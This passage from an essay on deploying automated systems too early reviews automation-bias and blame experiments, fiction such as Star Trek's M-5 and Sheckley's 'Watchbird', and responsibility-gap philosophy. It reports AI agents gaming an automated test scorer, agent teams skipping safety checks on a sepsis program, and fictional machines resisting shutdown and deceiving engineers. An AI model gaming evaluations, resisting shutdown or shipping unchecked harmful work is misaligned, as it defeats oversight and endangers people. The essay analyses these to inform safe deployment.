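The number of failures recorded can also depend on who counts them. A company that wants to reach the next stage has a reason to classify a doubtful case as harmless. The school districts in Austin and Atlanta had no such reason when they counted Waymo's cars passing their buses, and their counts helped show that the repair might not have worked. In a medical pilot, a pharmacist or a state agency could do the same by collecting complaints directly from patients.

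For a record to predict later performance, the early cases must also resemble the later ones. Waymo runs closed-course trials before phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. But a year of careful driving in Phoenix provides little evidence about how the cars will handle ice in Minneapolis. Even on familiar streets, the school bus fault went unnoticed for about four weeks, from the software's first release to its broad deployment. Perhaps too few of the updated cars met a stopped school bus, or nobody was looking for the problem.

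For rare and severe failures, limiting what a system can do is more useful than watching it for longer. Utah's pilot restricts the AI to a short list of skin treatments, so a mistake that reviewers miss is unlikely to be as dangerous as the wrong heart medication. Keeping Replit's agent away from the live database would have limited the harm in the same way. Autonomous weapons often have no mild failures to learn from, and the first mistake in a small trial could kill as many people as one after full deployment.

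## Experiments on human supervisors and on blame

Organizations often justify releasing an imperfect system by saying that a person will supervise it. Uber had safety drivers in its test cars, and crews supervised the Patriot missile system. Psychologists test this argument by giving people an automated aid that is sometimes wrong and counting how many of its mistakes they miss.

### Following the computer

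*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was highly reliable but not perfect. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the participants were 80 student volunteers, half in each group.

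The students without the computer did better. Those who had it made omission errors, missing problems that the computer didn't flag, and commission errors, following its advice when other information showed that it was wrong. According to Aviation Today, their response rate was not "even close" to that of the students who relied on the instruments alone. Both groups could see the same instruments, so the students with the computer most likely did worse because they checked them less.

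Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits through similar scenarios. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. The pilots also tended to remember seeing information that had not been there, so investigators should be wary of relying on a crew's memory of what was on a screen.

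In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This may be because people can learn to question a recommendation, but have nothing to question when the computer doesn't give one. Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems and to follow bad advice.

### Friend or enemy

In the largest experiment on a military task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, and the person could switch to it. The researchers described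 some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing testing. They randomized whether the advice was right.

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI. With other factors held constant, it was 20% for those with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Harder rounds raised the switching rate by about 3.5 percentage points. People who got every practice round right switched on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

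Switching isn't always a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, even though those rounds had no time limit. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little to lose by taking advice. The switching rate therefore measures how much people relied on the adviser, but not whether they relied on it too much.

### West Point cadets

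*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment, run in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It measures automation bias using the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

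The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0%. The advice was wrong in about half the rounds, so when counting only those rounds, both percentages are about twice as high. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI, and trust in AI, the researchers estimated that wrong advice misled the cadets 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%.

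The cadets also took testing into account, switching in 8.5% of rounds when the description said the adviser was extensively tested and in 4.6% when it said the adviser was still undergoing testing. The civilians, who lacked the cadets' training, switched in between 11% and 12% of rounds either way. This may be the study's most useful result for an organization planning an early release, because an honest label roughly halved the cadets' reliance on an unproven adviser but made almost no difference to the civilians.

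Military education may not be the reason. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, and they took part three years later, after chatbots had become common. They also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. The researchers adjusted for this, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. Fewer than half of the cadets they invited completed the survey, and none of them had yet served as an officer.

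Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The analysis covers 1,592 civilian rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, someone who kept a correct answer would count as having rejected the advice.

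Even so, people sometimes reject correct information from a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew did not accept this.

A supervisor can therefore make a good system worse. Suppose an AI classifies 1,000 aircraft and gets 990 right. A supervisor who catches 80% of its mistakes but also overrules 1% of its correct answers leaves about 12 mistakes instead of ten. If the AI gets only 800 right, a supervisor with the same rates reduces the mistakes from 200 to 48.

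This supports the argument for human supervision of an immature system, provided that the supervisor catches 80% of its mistakes. That becomes less likely as the system improves. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

### Taking back the wheel

A supervisor who notices a problem still has to act in time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers regain control of an automated car. The average is typically a few seconds. Drivers were faster in urgent situations and when they weren't holding a device or looking at something else. They were also faster when warned by a sound or vibration than when they got only a visual warning or none.

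Drivers who had already been through one takeover in the experiment were faster the next time. That suggests practice helps, but these drivers also knew that another emergency was likely. A commuter whose car has driven perfectly for six months has had no recent practice and has little reason to expect an emergency.

The average takeover time can also be misleading. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers can be much slower than the average and that collisions come from these outliers. If drivers take three seconds on average but one in ten takes six, a car that gives four seconds' warning will leave one driver in ten too late. The studies also measured how quickly people took control, not how well they drove afterward, so a driver who took the wheel in two seconds and then swerved into the next lane would still have a good takeover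 time.

### Teams of AI agents

If people miss a machine's mistakes, developers might want other machines to check its work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model. They studied how the machines behave, not whom people blame.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. A team had one manager and eight coders, each responsible for part of the program.

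With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs, so they missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients in the test. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer who has tested an agent alone therefore can't assume that a team of them will be as safe, and can learn little about a team's safety on one task by testing it on another.

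The teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it if they discovered this. On the sepsis task, these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap between teams and single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders, who are less likely to help when others are present. The explanation is weaker for the news task, where the same behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model.

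Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the manager brought the gain to 32 points.

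All five models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, so other companies' agents may behave differently. The comparison also assumes the single agent's choice was right, although catching more cases meant treating more people who didn't have sepsis. But never running the finished program is a problem however a team weighs safety against cost.

### Whom people blame

When a supervisor and a machine both fail, people tend to blame the supervisor more. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked 786 Americans to read about cars that had killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and could step in. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

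In one story, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver steered into a pedestrian. The driver who made the mistake scored between 81 and 87, and the other between 16 and 22, whether each was human or machine. In the other story, the main driver headed straight for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both made a mistake.

| Main driver | Second driver | Main driver's blame | Second driver's blame |
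|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

Humans received similar blame scores whether their partner was a human or a machine. Machines scored 11 to 15 points lower with a human partner than with another machine, but most of the blame they avoided did not pass to the human. This differs a little from Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the operator absorbs the blame. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the result.

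The researchers found the same pattern in a second study, which also included a fully automated car. The car's passenger had no control over it but still received a score of about 30.

The final version of the research, published in 2020, added two studies in which participants read realistic newspaper articles about crashes where both drivers had failed. Among 375 people recruited online, the human scored about 11 points higher than the machine. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the difference was 2.6 points, still statistically significant but down from about 17 in the first two studies. Since the last two studies used the same kind of article, the online volunteers probably favored the machine more strongly than the public does.

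### Blame without control

People may blame a driver even when they recognize that the driver could do little. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) had 250 people read about a car that suddenly prompted its driver to take over. The driver didn't, and the car crashed. In some versions the driver had been paying attention, in some they were using the entertainment system, and in others their mind had wandered.

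Participants understood that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash. But they held the driver far more responsible than the car (by about 65 points out of 100) or its manufacturer (by about 56). They blamed drivers whose minds had wandered about as much as those who had chosen to look at a screen. Participants who thought the driver less able to prevent the crash did not assign less blame to the driver or more to the manufacturer.

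It can be reasonable to blame a distracted driver who was unable to react, because the driver may have caused the distraction, as the Tempe safety driver did by watching a program. It is harder to justify blaming a driver whose mind wandered, because attention predictably drifts when people watch a machine that seldom needs help, and the manufacturer can foresee this.

Some studies seem to contradict these findings, but they compare a machine acting alone with a human acting alone, whereas Awad and colleagues compare partners in the same car. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes one such study, in which people judged a crash caused by automation more harshly than an equally severe crash caused by a human, and thought the victims deserved more compensation. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across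 Driving Conditions* (2026) cites another, in which people held manufacturers and the government more responsible when the car was autonomous.

If both findings are right, people will blame a company less for a crash if a safety driver was on board. The company would have a reason to keep safety drivers even if they prevented very few crashes.

### Blame in war

The few experiments on military cases show a somewhat different pattern from those on cars. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot, either a human or an AI, instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Participants were quite willing to hold the AI morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. The difference may be because the general, unlike the second driver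 in a shared car, wasn't watching and had no chance to step in.

People may also judge a human's choices differently from a machine's. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarizes a study of a drone strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but put a child's life at risk. Participants blamed a human pilot much more for canceling the strike than for launching it, but they blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice.

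Commanders' sense of responsibility also matters because it may affect how carefully they use a weapon. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, about 40 people gave orders to a human or a robot and then rated how responsible they felt for the outcome. The average was 82% when they commanded the robot, 81% when they commanded the human, and 56% when they were only intermediaries. There was no sign that commanding a robot made people feel less responsible, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. The robot also carried out specific orders, unlike a weapon that picks its own target. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm and military AI, suggests that operators may feel less responsible when they defer to automation, and calls for more research.

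### From the laboratory to a crew and a jury

Missile crews could perform better or worse than the participants in these experiments. Crews train for months and know that a mistake can kill people, so they may check more carefully than a volunteer classifying aircraft in an online survey. But the advice in that survey was wrong half the time, while a crew may sit through hundreds of quiet shifts before its first false alarm. None of the experiments reproduces that boredom, so a real crew could easily accept false targets more often than the participants did.

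An army could directly measure how often crews accept false tracks by adding a few to ordinary shifts, with the launchers disabled. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners examine.

Jurors also differ from people who read a short story online because they hear from both sides' experts, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another before deciding. Awad and colleagues expected that juries would let manufacturers off too lightly when the driver and the car had both made mistakes. The jury in Benavides did blame the driver more than Tesla, but it also punished the company heavily. One verdict isn't enough to show whether the expectation was right, and mock trials with group deliberation would test it better than another online survey.

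## What fiction shows about early deployment

Most of the experiments on blame asked people to judge invented accidents described in a few sentences. Science fiction writers have worked out similar cases at greater length, including the decisions that inventors, officials and commanders make before anything goes wrong. Readers can ask whether a sensible person would have made each decision, and what a simple check at that point would have revealed. A story can't show how often machines fail, though, because its author decides how it ends.

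### The M-5 on trial

"The Ultimate Computer", a *Star Trek* television episode written by D. C. Fontana from a story by the mathematician Laurence Wolfe, first aired in March 1968. In it, Starfleet, the space navy of a future federation of planets, tests whether a computer called the M-5 can run a starship. Commodore Robert Wesley has it installed on the *Enterprise* and leaves Captain James Kirk with 20 of his 430 crew. The M-5 has already done well in simulations, and *Real Life in Star Trek, The Ultimate Computer* (2021) quotes dialogue in which Wesley expects "a revolution in space technology" if it does equally well on a real ship. In the Pentagon's terms, the M-5 has finished developmental testing and is starting operational testing. Its inventor, Richard Daystrom, had built four earlier models, none of them entirely successful, according to the fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha.

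The M-5 performs well at first. It puts the ship into orbit around a planet and recommends who should land there. It leaves out Kirk as nonessential and replaces his choice of geologist with a more junior one who knows the area from serving on a merchant ship. It then wins an unannounced mock battle against two starships, reacting faster than any crew could. Wesley sends the computer his compliments and calls Kirk "Captain Dunsel", after the academy slang "dunsel" for a part that serves no purpose.

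Before the mock battle, the M-5 began shutting off power to some decks while drawing more power for itself. Daystrom correctly said that those decks were empty, but that didn't account for the extra power, and the drill began before anyone found out what it was for.

The M-5 next leaves its course to attack an unmanned ore freighter, the *Woden*, and destroys it with live torpedoes. Kirk tries to regain control but can't. The M-5 surrounds itself with a force field and kills an engineer who tries to disconnect its power supply. Two officers then work to cut its steering controls, but find that it has rerouted them and left the old circuits active as a decoy. When four crewed starships arrive for the main war game, the M-5 fires on them at full power, killing 53 people on the *Lexington* and everyone aboard the *Excalibur*. Kirk can't warn the other ships because the M-5 controls the radio.

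The mock battle had given Starfleet much less evidence than Wesley thought. One success in one trial cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate as high as 95%. The attack on the unmanned freighter was far more informative, but by then the crew could no longer act on what they had learned. As the ship's doctor, Leonard McCoy, says, "Fantastic machine, the M-5. No off switch." Starfleet could have given the crew a radio and a power cutoff that both worked independently of the computer. It could also have used more unmanned freighters as targets in the war game.

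### Who answers for the M-5

Daystrom is the obvious person to blame. He waits until after the engineer's death to tell the crew that he copied patterns from a human mind into the M-5, and he reveals only later that the mind was his own. He resists shutting the machine down even after it has killed, telling McCoy, "You don't shut a child off when it makes a mistake." When asked to reason with the M-5, he breaks down and rages about colleagues who laughed at him and built careers on his work. McCoy says Daystrom will have to be committed for treatment. If Daystrom was already seriously ill when he built the M-5, he deserves less moral blame, but someone else should have been checking his work.

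When the *Enterprise* opens fire, Wesley assumes that Kirk is attacking and asks for permission to destroy the ship, which Starfleet grants. Wesley's assumption is strange, since he is the officer who had the computer installed. A reader commenting on Atkinson and Myers's *Star Trek Re-Watch* (2010) asks why nobody on the other ships thought of a malfunction.

Kirk is closer to Elish's moral crumple zone than the Tempe safety driver was. He distrusted the M-5, at first let it make only small course changes, and gave way when Daystrom and his science officer, Spock, urged him to let the test proceed. He ordered it switched off once it had destroyed the freighter. He could have halted the trial to investigate the power drain, so he isn't entirely blameless. But no legal standard for commanders could reasonably require them to stop a machine that has locked them out.

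The command that approved the trial also bears some responsibility. McCoy says, "The government bought it, then Daystrom had to make it work." *Real Life in Star Trek* reads this line to mean that the government pays for unproven ideas and then demands results, much as the US Army bought the Sergeant York gun before realistic tests. Someone at Starfleet also decided to give a prototype control of working weapons and send crewed ships against it, which would have been reckless with any new computer, whoever designed it.

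Nobody in the episode asks who made that decision. The war game ends when Kirk persuades the M-5 that it has committed murder and deserves to die, and it shuts itself down. Wesley then holds his fire, and the survivors talk about Daystrom's treatment and about whether machines can feel compassion.

Commentators, like the script, have mostly focused on Daystrom, the M-5's inventor. The essay *Star Trek (1966-69)* attributes the machine's behavior to his unstable mind, and Reactor's *The Ultimate Computer* finds him a more compelling subject than the M-5. Memory Alpha describes a draft script for a later series in which an admiral blames the disaster on Daystrom's having worked almost alone, which is closer to the question of oversight but still about the inventor.

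Daystrom's breakdown makes a better scene than a meeting to approve the M-5. It also gives Starfleet a comfortable explanation, since it can treat and replace one sick man while everyone else keeps their job. His illness may explain why the M-5 attacked, but not why the crew had no way to stop it.

### The watchbirds

Robert Sheckley's *Watchbird* (1953) opens with the approval meeting for watchbirds, flying machines that detect the unusual brain waves and glandular activity of a person about to commit murder and knock the attacker down with an electric shock. Seven companies have government contracts to build them. Some murderers don't give off these signals, so a basic watchbird would stop only about 70% of murders. The engineers have therefore added learning circuits to help the machines recognize the rest, and each watchbird sends what it learns to all the others.

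One of the manufacturers, Gelsen, objects to the learning circuits but has trouble explaining why. He says only that there may be a "moral danger" in letting a machine make decisions that belong to people. The government representative reminds him of his own testimony that the watchbirds need the circuits to be fully efficient. The representative adds that there is no other way to stop a murderer before he strikes, and that restricting the machines on philosophical grounds would be unfair to future victims. Another manufacturer says that watchbirds will only reinforce decisions that honest men have always made. Gelsen gives in. The factories have been ready for months, and one company promises its first deliveries within a week.

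The representative makes the same argument that RAND's researchers made for driverless cars, that people die while others wait for a better machine. It deserves an answer, but it doesn't address Gelsen's objection, because he wanted to keep the watchbirds and remove their learning circuits. If 10,000 people a year would otherwise be murdered, the basic model would save 7,000 of them, and the circuits could save at most 3,000 more. The government could have sent the basic model everywhere and tried the learning version in one town, disconnected from the rest of the network.

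Gelsen's chief engineer, Macintyre, also misses the point. He assumes that Gelsen is afraid the machines will wake up and try to rule the world, and assures him that they are no more conscious than a thermometer. Macintyre is right about that, but Gelsen's better argument is that the watchbirds act on what they learn and "no one is monitoring them".

### A definition without people in it

The engineers have defined murder as an act of violence in which one living organism stops the functions of another. The definition doesn't mention human beings. At first this causes no trouble. The watchbirds stop an armed robber and a hired killer, and violent crime falls by half, then by half again. Gelsen decides he was wrong to worry.

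Then a watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker. Gelsen tells the meatpackers to mechanize and assumes the circuits need a small adjustment. Soon the machines stop an execution, a farmer whipping his horse, hunters, and fishermen. An old man with a weak heart dies when a watchbird shocks him for trying to swat a fly. A surgeon has to watch a patient die because a watchbird treats the operation as an attack.

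The government orders a temporary shutdown, but the manufacturers can switch off a watchbird only when it comes in for its weekly inspection. After one company switches off about a quarter of its machines, the remaining watchbirds add themselves to the list of living organisms and stop coming in. They go on to protect cars, radios and the soil, so drivers can't turn off their engines and farmers can't plow.

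The error was in the engineers' definition from the start, and the learning circuits spread it and made it worse. A man killing a cow fits the definition exactly. If the engineers had read it to a butcher, a farmer and a surgeon, they would have found the problem in an afternoon. The watchbird is a clearer case of premature deployment than most real ones, judged by how easily its makers could have found the error.

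The watchbirds also measure their results badly. They count murders by their own expanding definition, so the total rises as they add rabbits and flies. They take the rise as evidence that mild shocks don't work, and start giving lethal ones. Meanwhile the number of people murdered by other people rises by half, because the watchbirds are busy guarding cars and killing spiders. As a precaution, the police captain had kept a few homicide detectives on duty until he could see how the machines performed.

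Once the project has failed, the president of one company declares that it belonged to the government, which must accept both the moral and the financial responsibility. A few weeks earlier the same men had been ready to take credit for saving the world. Gelsen is more honest. "It's me. It's everyone," he tells Macintyre. But "everyone" is too vague to be useful, because each person could have done something different. The engineers could have written a more careful definition, the representative could have looked into an objection instead of brushing it aside, and Gelsen could have stopped building a machine he distrusted.

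### The Hawks

The government responds with another machine, the Hawk, which is faster, armored and built to hunt watchbirds, and also has learning circuits. Gelsen objects again, but the representative orders production to begin within the week and warns that refusing would be treason. To save time, the engineers leave out remote control and any circuits that would restrict what the Hawks may attack. In the story's last lines, a Hawk discovers that there are other living organisms to kill.

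Gelsen's plan is to let the watchbirds wear out, which Macintyre estimates would take between six months and a year. With famine already beginning, waiting that long could kill a great many people. The representative has good reason to hurry, but he doesn't need to accept every shortcut. A Hawk designed to stop working after a month could hunt just as well in the meantime. The Hawks destroy 72 watchbirds one day and 50 the next. At 50 a day, they would need more than three months to destroy 5,000, which is long enough to design a safer model and replace the first ones as they stop working.

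### Better weapons, too soon

Arthur C. Clarke's "Superiority" (1951) is about an army that loses a war by repeatedly replacing working weapons with more advanced ones that aren't ready. Its narrator, a defeated commander, is writing to the court that will sentence him. His side began the war with more ships and stronger weapons. Then Norden, its new chief of research, persuaded the commanders that the old weapons had reached their limits and that the army needed radically new ones.

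Acquisition Talk's *A cautionary tale of trying to leap-frog at expense of proven tech* (2019) describes three inventions. The Sphere of Annihilation can disintegrate matter but runs into technical problems, and the enemy captures territory while the fleet waits for it. The Battle Analyzer is a computer that directs the fighting. According to the study guide SuperSummary, it wins a great victory, but the enemy then learns that it depends on a single unarmed ship and attacks that ship. The Exponential Field conceals warships from the enemy, but each use slightly distorts their equipment, and the distortions add up until the fleet is in chaos.

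The Exponential Field would have looked excellent in a short demonstration. Like the Patriot's clock error, its fault grew with use, so only a long trial would have exposed it. The Analyzer instead needed a test against an opponent who was free to look for its weakest point.

The narrator is a biased witness. He detests Norden, with whom he shares a cell, and has a motive to tell the court that the scientist lost the war. But Norden could not have done so unless commanders had accepted his plans. Clarke also arranges the plot so that every new weapon fails, while the enemy wins by building large numbers of old ones. In real wars, new technology sometimes succeeds. Radar was new in 1940, and Britain was right not to wait for a better version.

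A reader commenting on Acquisition Talk connects the story to a dispute in the US Air Force around 1950 over whether to improve existing weapons or search for entirely new ones. A reply recommends continually trying new equipment in realistic conditions and gradually expanding its use. Norden's side could have done this while keeping its old weapons until it knew the new ones worked.

### Machines that fight back

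The fictional M-5 and watchbirds both resist being switched off. The Patriot system at Dhahran failed because of a rounding error that grew the longer it ran, and restarting it would have taken about a minute. The Mark 14 torpedo's exploder jammed. Publicly documented failures more often come from narrow faults like these, from bad data, or from crews who were never taught what to do when the machine was wrong. Fiction writers have a good reason to prefer resistance, since a hostile machine gives the hero an opponent. But an official who learned about risk from such plots might watch for signs of rebellion and overlook routine checks, such as how long the system had been running.

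Fiction can also deal with ordinary faults. Epstein's *The Case of the Killer Robot* (1989) tells a story for computing students through mock newspaper articles, a journal article and an interview. An industrial robot crushes its operator, and a prosecutor charges the programmer, Randy Samuels, with manslaughter. Epstein's *Silicon Valley Programmer Indicted For Manslaughter* explains that Samuels had misread the symbols in a formula, so his code used averages where it should have used rates of change.

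Later articles give readers reason to question several managers as well as Samuels, whose carelessness seemed solely to blame in the first article. Managers had warned that "heads would roll" if the team missed its deadline, according to *Developers of "Killer Robot" Worked Under Enormous Stress*. *Silicon Techtronics Promised To Deliver a Safe Robot* reports that operators received about eight hours of training, although the contract called for 40. An employee also admits to faking the software tests. The *Star Trek* episode instead shifts its focus from an institution's trial to one man's illness.

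Duck of Minerva (2013), a blog on international politics, points out that American science fiction is also full of armed robots that cause no alarm. Resistance is also no longer entirely fictional. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Platformer reports that the agents already had a way to get the answers but expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them, and tried to fool it. Unlike the M-5, they were not fighting to survive, but a test plan should no longer assume that software will not interfere with the test.

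These plots also favor the doubter, since Kirk's bad feeling about the M-5 and Gelsen's about the watchbirds both turn out to be right. In *Star Trek Re-Watch*, Atkinson credits Kirk's instinct with seeing what the scientists had missed. Myers is closer to the truth in saying that viewers are "just waiting for M-5 to mess up". They know what kind of story they are watching, while a real captain has to decide without knowing whether the machine will fail. Experienced people have also had bad feelings about machines that went on to work well. A story about a manufacturer who held back a sound watchbird for five years would have to follow the people murdered in the meantime, and would be just as instructive.

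### Do these stories change minds?

Supporters of autonomous weapons sometimes argue that the public opposes them because of films such as *The Terminator*. Lawyers, Guns and Money (2018) quotes a theory of how this could happen from the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave. They propose that audiences form "synthetic experiences" from stories, rather than simply discarding the fiction and keeping the facts, and that these experiences affect how they understand real politics.

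Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the argument about weapons in a survey experiment published in 2018, which they summarize on the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Several of these featured killer robots. Half the participants answered the film questions first, which reminded them of science fiction before they gave their views. The researchers also varied whether the survey called the weapons "killer robots".

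Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that calling a campaign against these weapons the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" did not change support for it. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Asking the questions about films first increased opposition further, but only among the most devoted viewers.

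Of the two results about devoted viewers, the extra opposition after a reminder is better evidence of an effect, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions. The other result is weaker because nobody assigned people to watch science fiction, so heavy viewers may differ in other ways, such as age or politics, that also affect their views on weapons. The reminder result comes from a small group, however. If the most devoted viewers were a tenth of the sample, each half would include about 50 of them, and chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. In the full sample, with 500 people in each half, chance could produce a gap of about 6 points, so the survey could also have missed a small effect on the general public.

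The experiment measured only the effect of reminding people of films. Almost every American has heard of the Terminator, including the participants who answered the questions about weapons first. Growing up with such stories could have made both halves of the sample equally wary, and comparing them would not reveal that effect. Young and Carpenter answer that few participants mentioned science fiction when explaining their fears in their own words. Most gave moral or tactical reasons. This is evidence against a strong influence, but if Daniel and Musgrave are right, people may not know which of their beliefs came from a film.

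Fiction can shift other political attitudes. PoliSciData's *Dystopian Fiction Fans Might Actually Welcome Violence* summarizes three experiments by Calvert Jones and Celia Paris, also published in 2018, in which dystopian stories increased support for radical and violent political action. These results don't contradict Young and Carpenter's, because supporting a rebellion is very different from opposing a weapon.

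A survey of the public also provides little evidence about how fiction affects the few hundred people who fund, test and approve weapons. Reynolds (2023) cites research suggesting that science fiction shaped how some policymakers thought about security during the Cold War, and notes that the 1977 film *Star Wars* became associated with the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to defend the country against nuclear missiles. A story can affect deployment if it influences the officials who approve weapons, even if it doesn't change the average voter's views.

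## Philosophical arguments about whether anyone is to blame

Gelsen, the manufacturer in "Watchbird", thinks everyone is to blame, but philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps argue that it can be unfair to blame anybody.

### Machines that learn

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the ordinary principle that people are responsible for what happens only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. With most machines, the operating manual describes what the machine does in normal use, so an operator who follows it is in control and is responsible for the result. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

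No manual can fully describe a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a robot dog that experiments with its walk, finds that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. Neither its programmers nor the child's parents told it to gallop. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so a better programmer could not have removed them all. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine's actions to be responsible for them. He still wants to keep these machines because he thinks societies need them for tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis.

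He also denies that good statistics close the gap, because knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance doesn't let anyone prevent the next error. But responsibility doesn't require that much control. A surgeon who knows that 3% of operations go wrong can't predict which ones will, and is still responsible for deciding to operate.

The argument is also weaker for software that a developer freezes before release, since testers can examine the version that people will use. Matthias allows an exception in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without properly warning buyers of its dangers. He sets this aside as "a different point", but it is the most important one for premature deployment.

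### Sparrow's argument against killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not made a mistake. It knows that they want to surrender, and it kills them for a reason, perhaps to avoid the cost of guarding prisoners or to avenge other robots. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom we should try instead, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

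1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, because of its nature, there is typically nobody whom we can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon chooses to do, because they could neither control nor predict it.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because the machine chose the target and the officer did not.
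4. The machine is not responsible, because we can't punish something that can't suffer.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. It is therefore wrong to fight with such weapons.

Sparrow bases Premise 1 on respect for the enemy. He says that we treat enemies like vermin if nobody takes responsibility for killing them, and that their families deserve to know who killed them and why. He accepts that every war includes some deaths for which nobody is responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically cause such deaths. But the premise is open to doubt. If soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign and machines would kill ten, most of the civilians at risk would presumably prefer the machines, even if nobody were to blame for the ten deaths.

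Premise 4 is more secure, at least for any foreseeable machine. Sparrow adds that a machine whose suffering mattered morally would be a person. Sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using machines, which was to avoid risking our own soldiers.

The argument depends most on premise 3. Sparrow excuses the programmers partly because they may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. In that case, he says, whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on the responsibility. That only moves the responsibility to the officer, so Sparrow needs a separate reason to excuse the officer.

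Sparrow grants that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible when a shell lands off target, because the officer accepted that risk. The same rule may well apply to a weapon that is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can always predict what it will do. Sparrow thinks a more advanced machine, acting on its own beliefs and goals, would be different because it would really make the choice itself, though he admits that what this means "must remain somewhat mysterious". He says existing weapons are still like artillery, so even if his argument about advanced machines succeeds, it gives no excuse to an officer who uses a Patriot battery.

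Sparrow compares advanced weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be responsible for them. The adults who command them don't fully control what they do. But the comparison also undermines his argument. We blame adults who arm children and send them to fight, partly because nobody can count on a child to use a gun well, so the adults' lack of control makes their decision worse.

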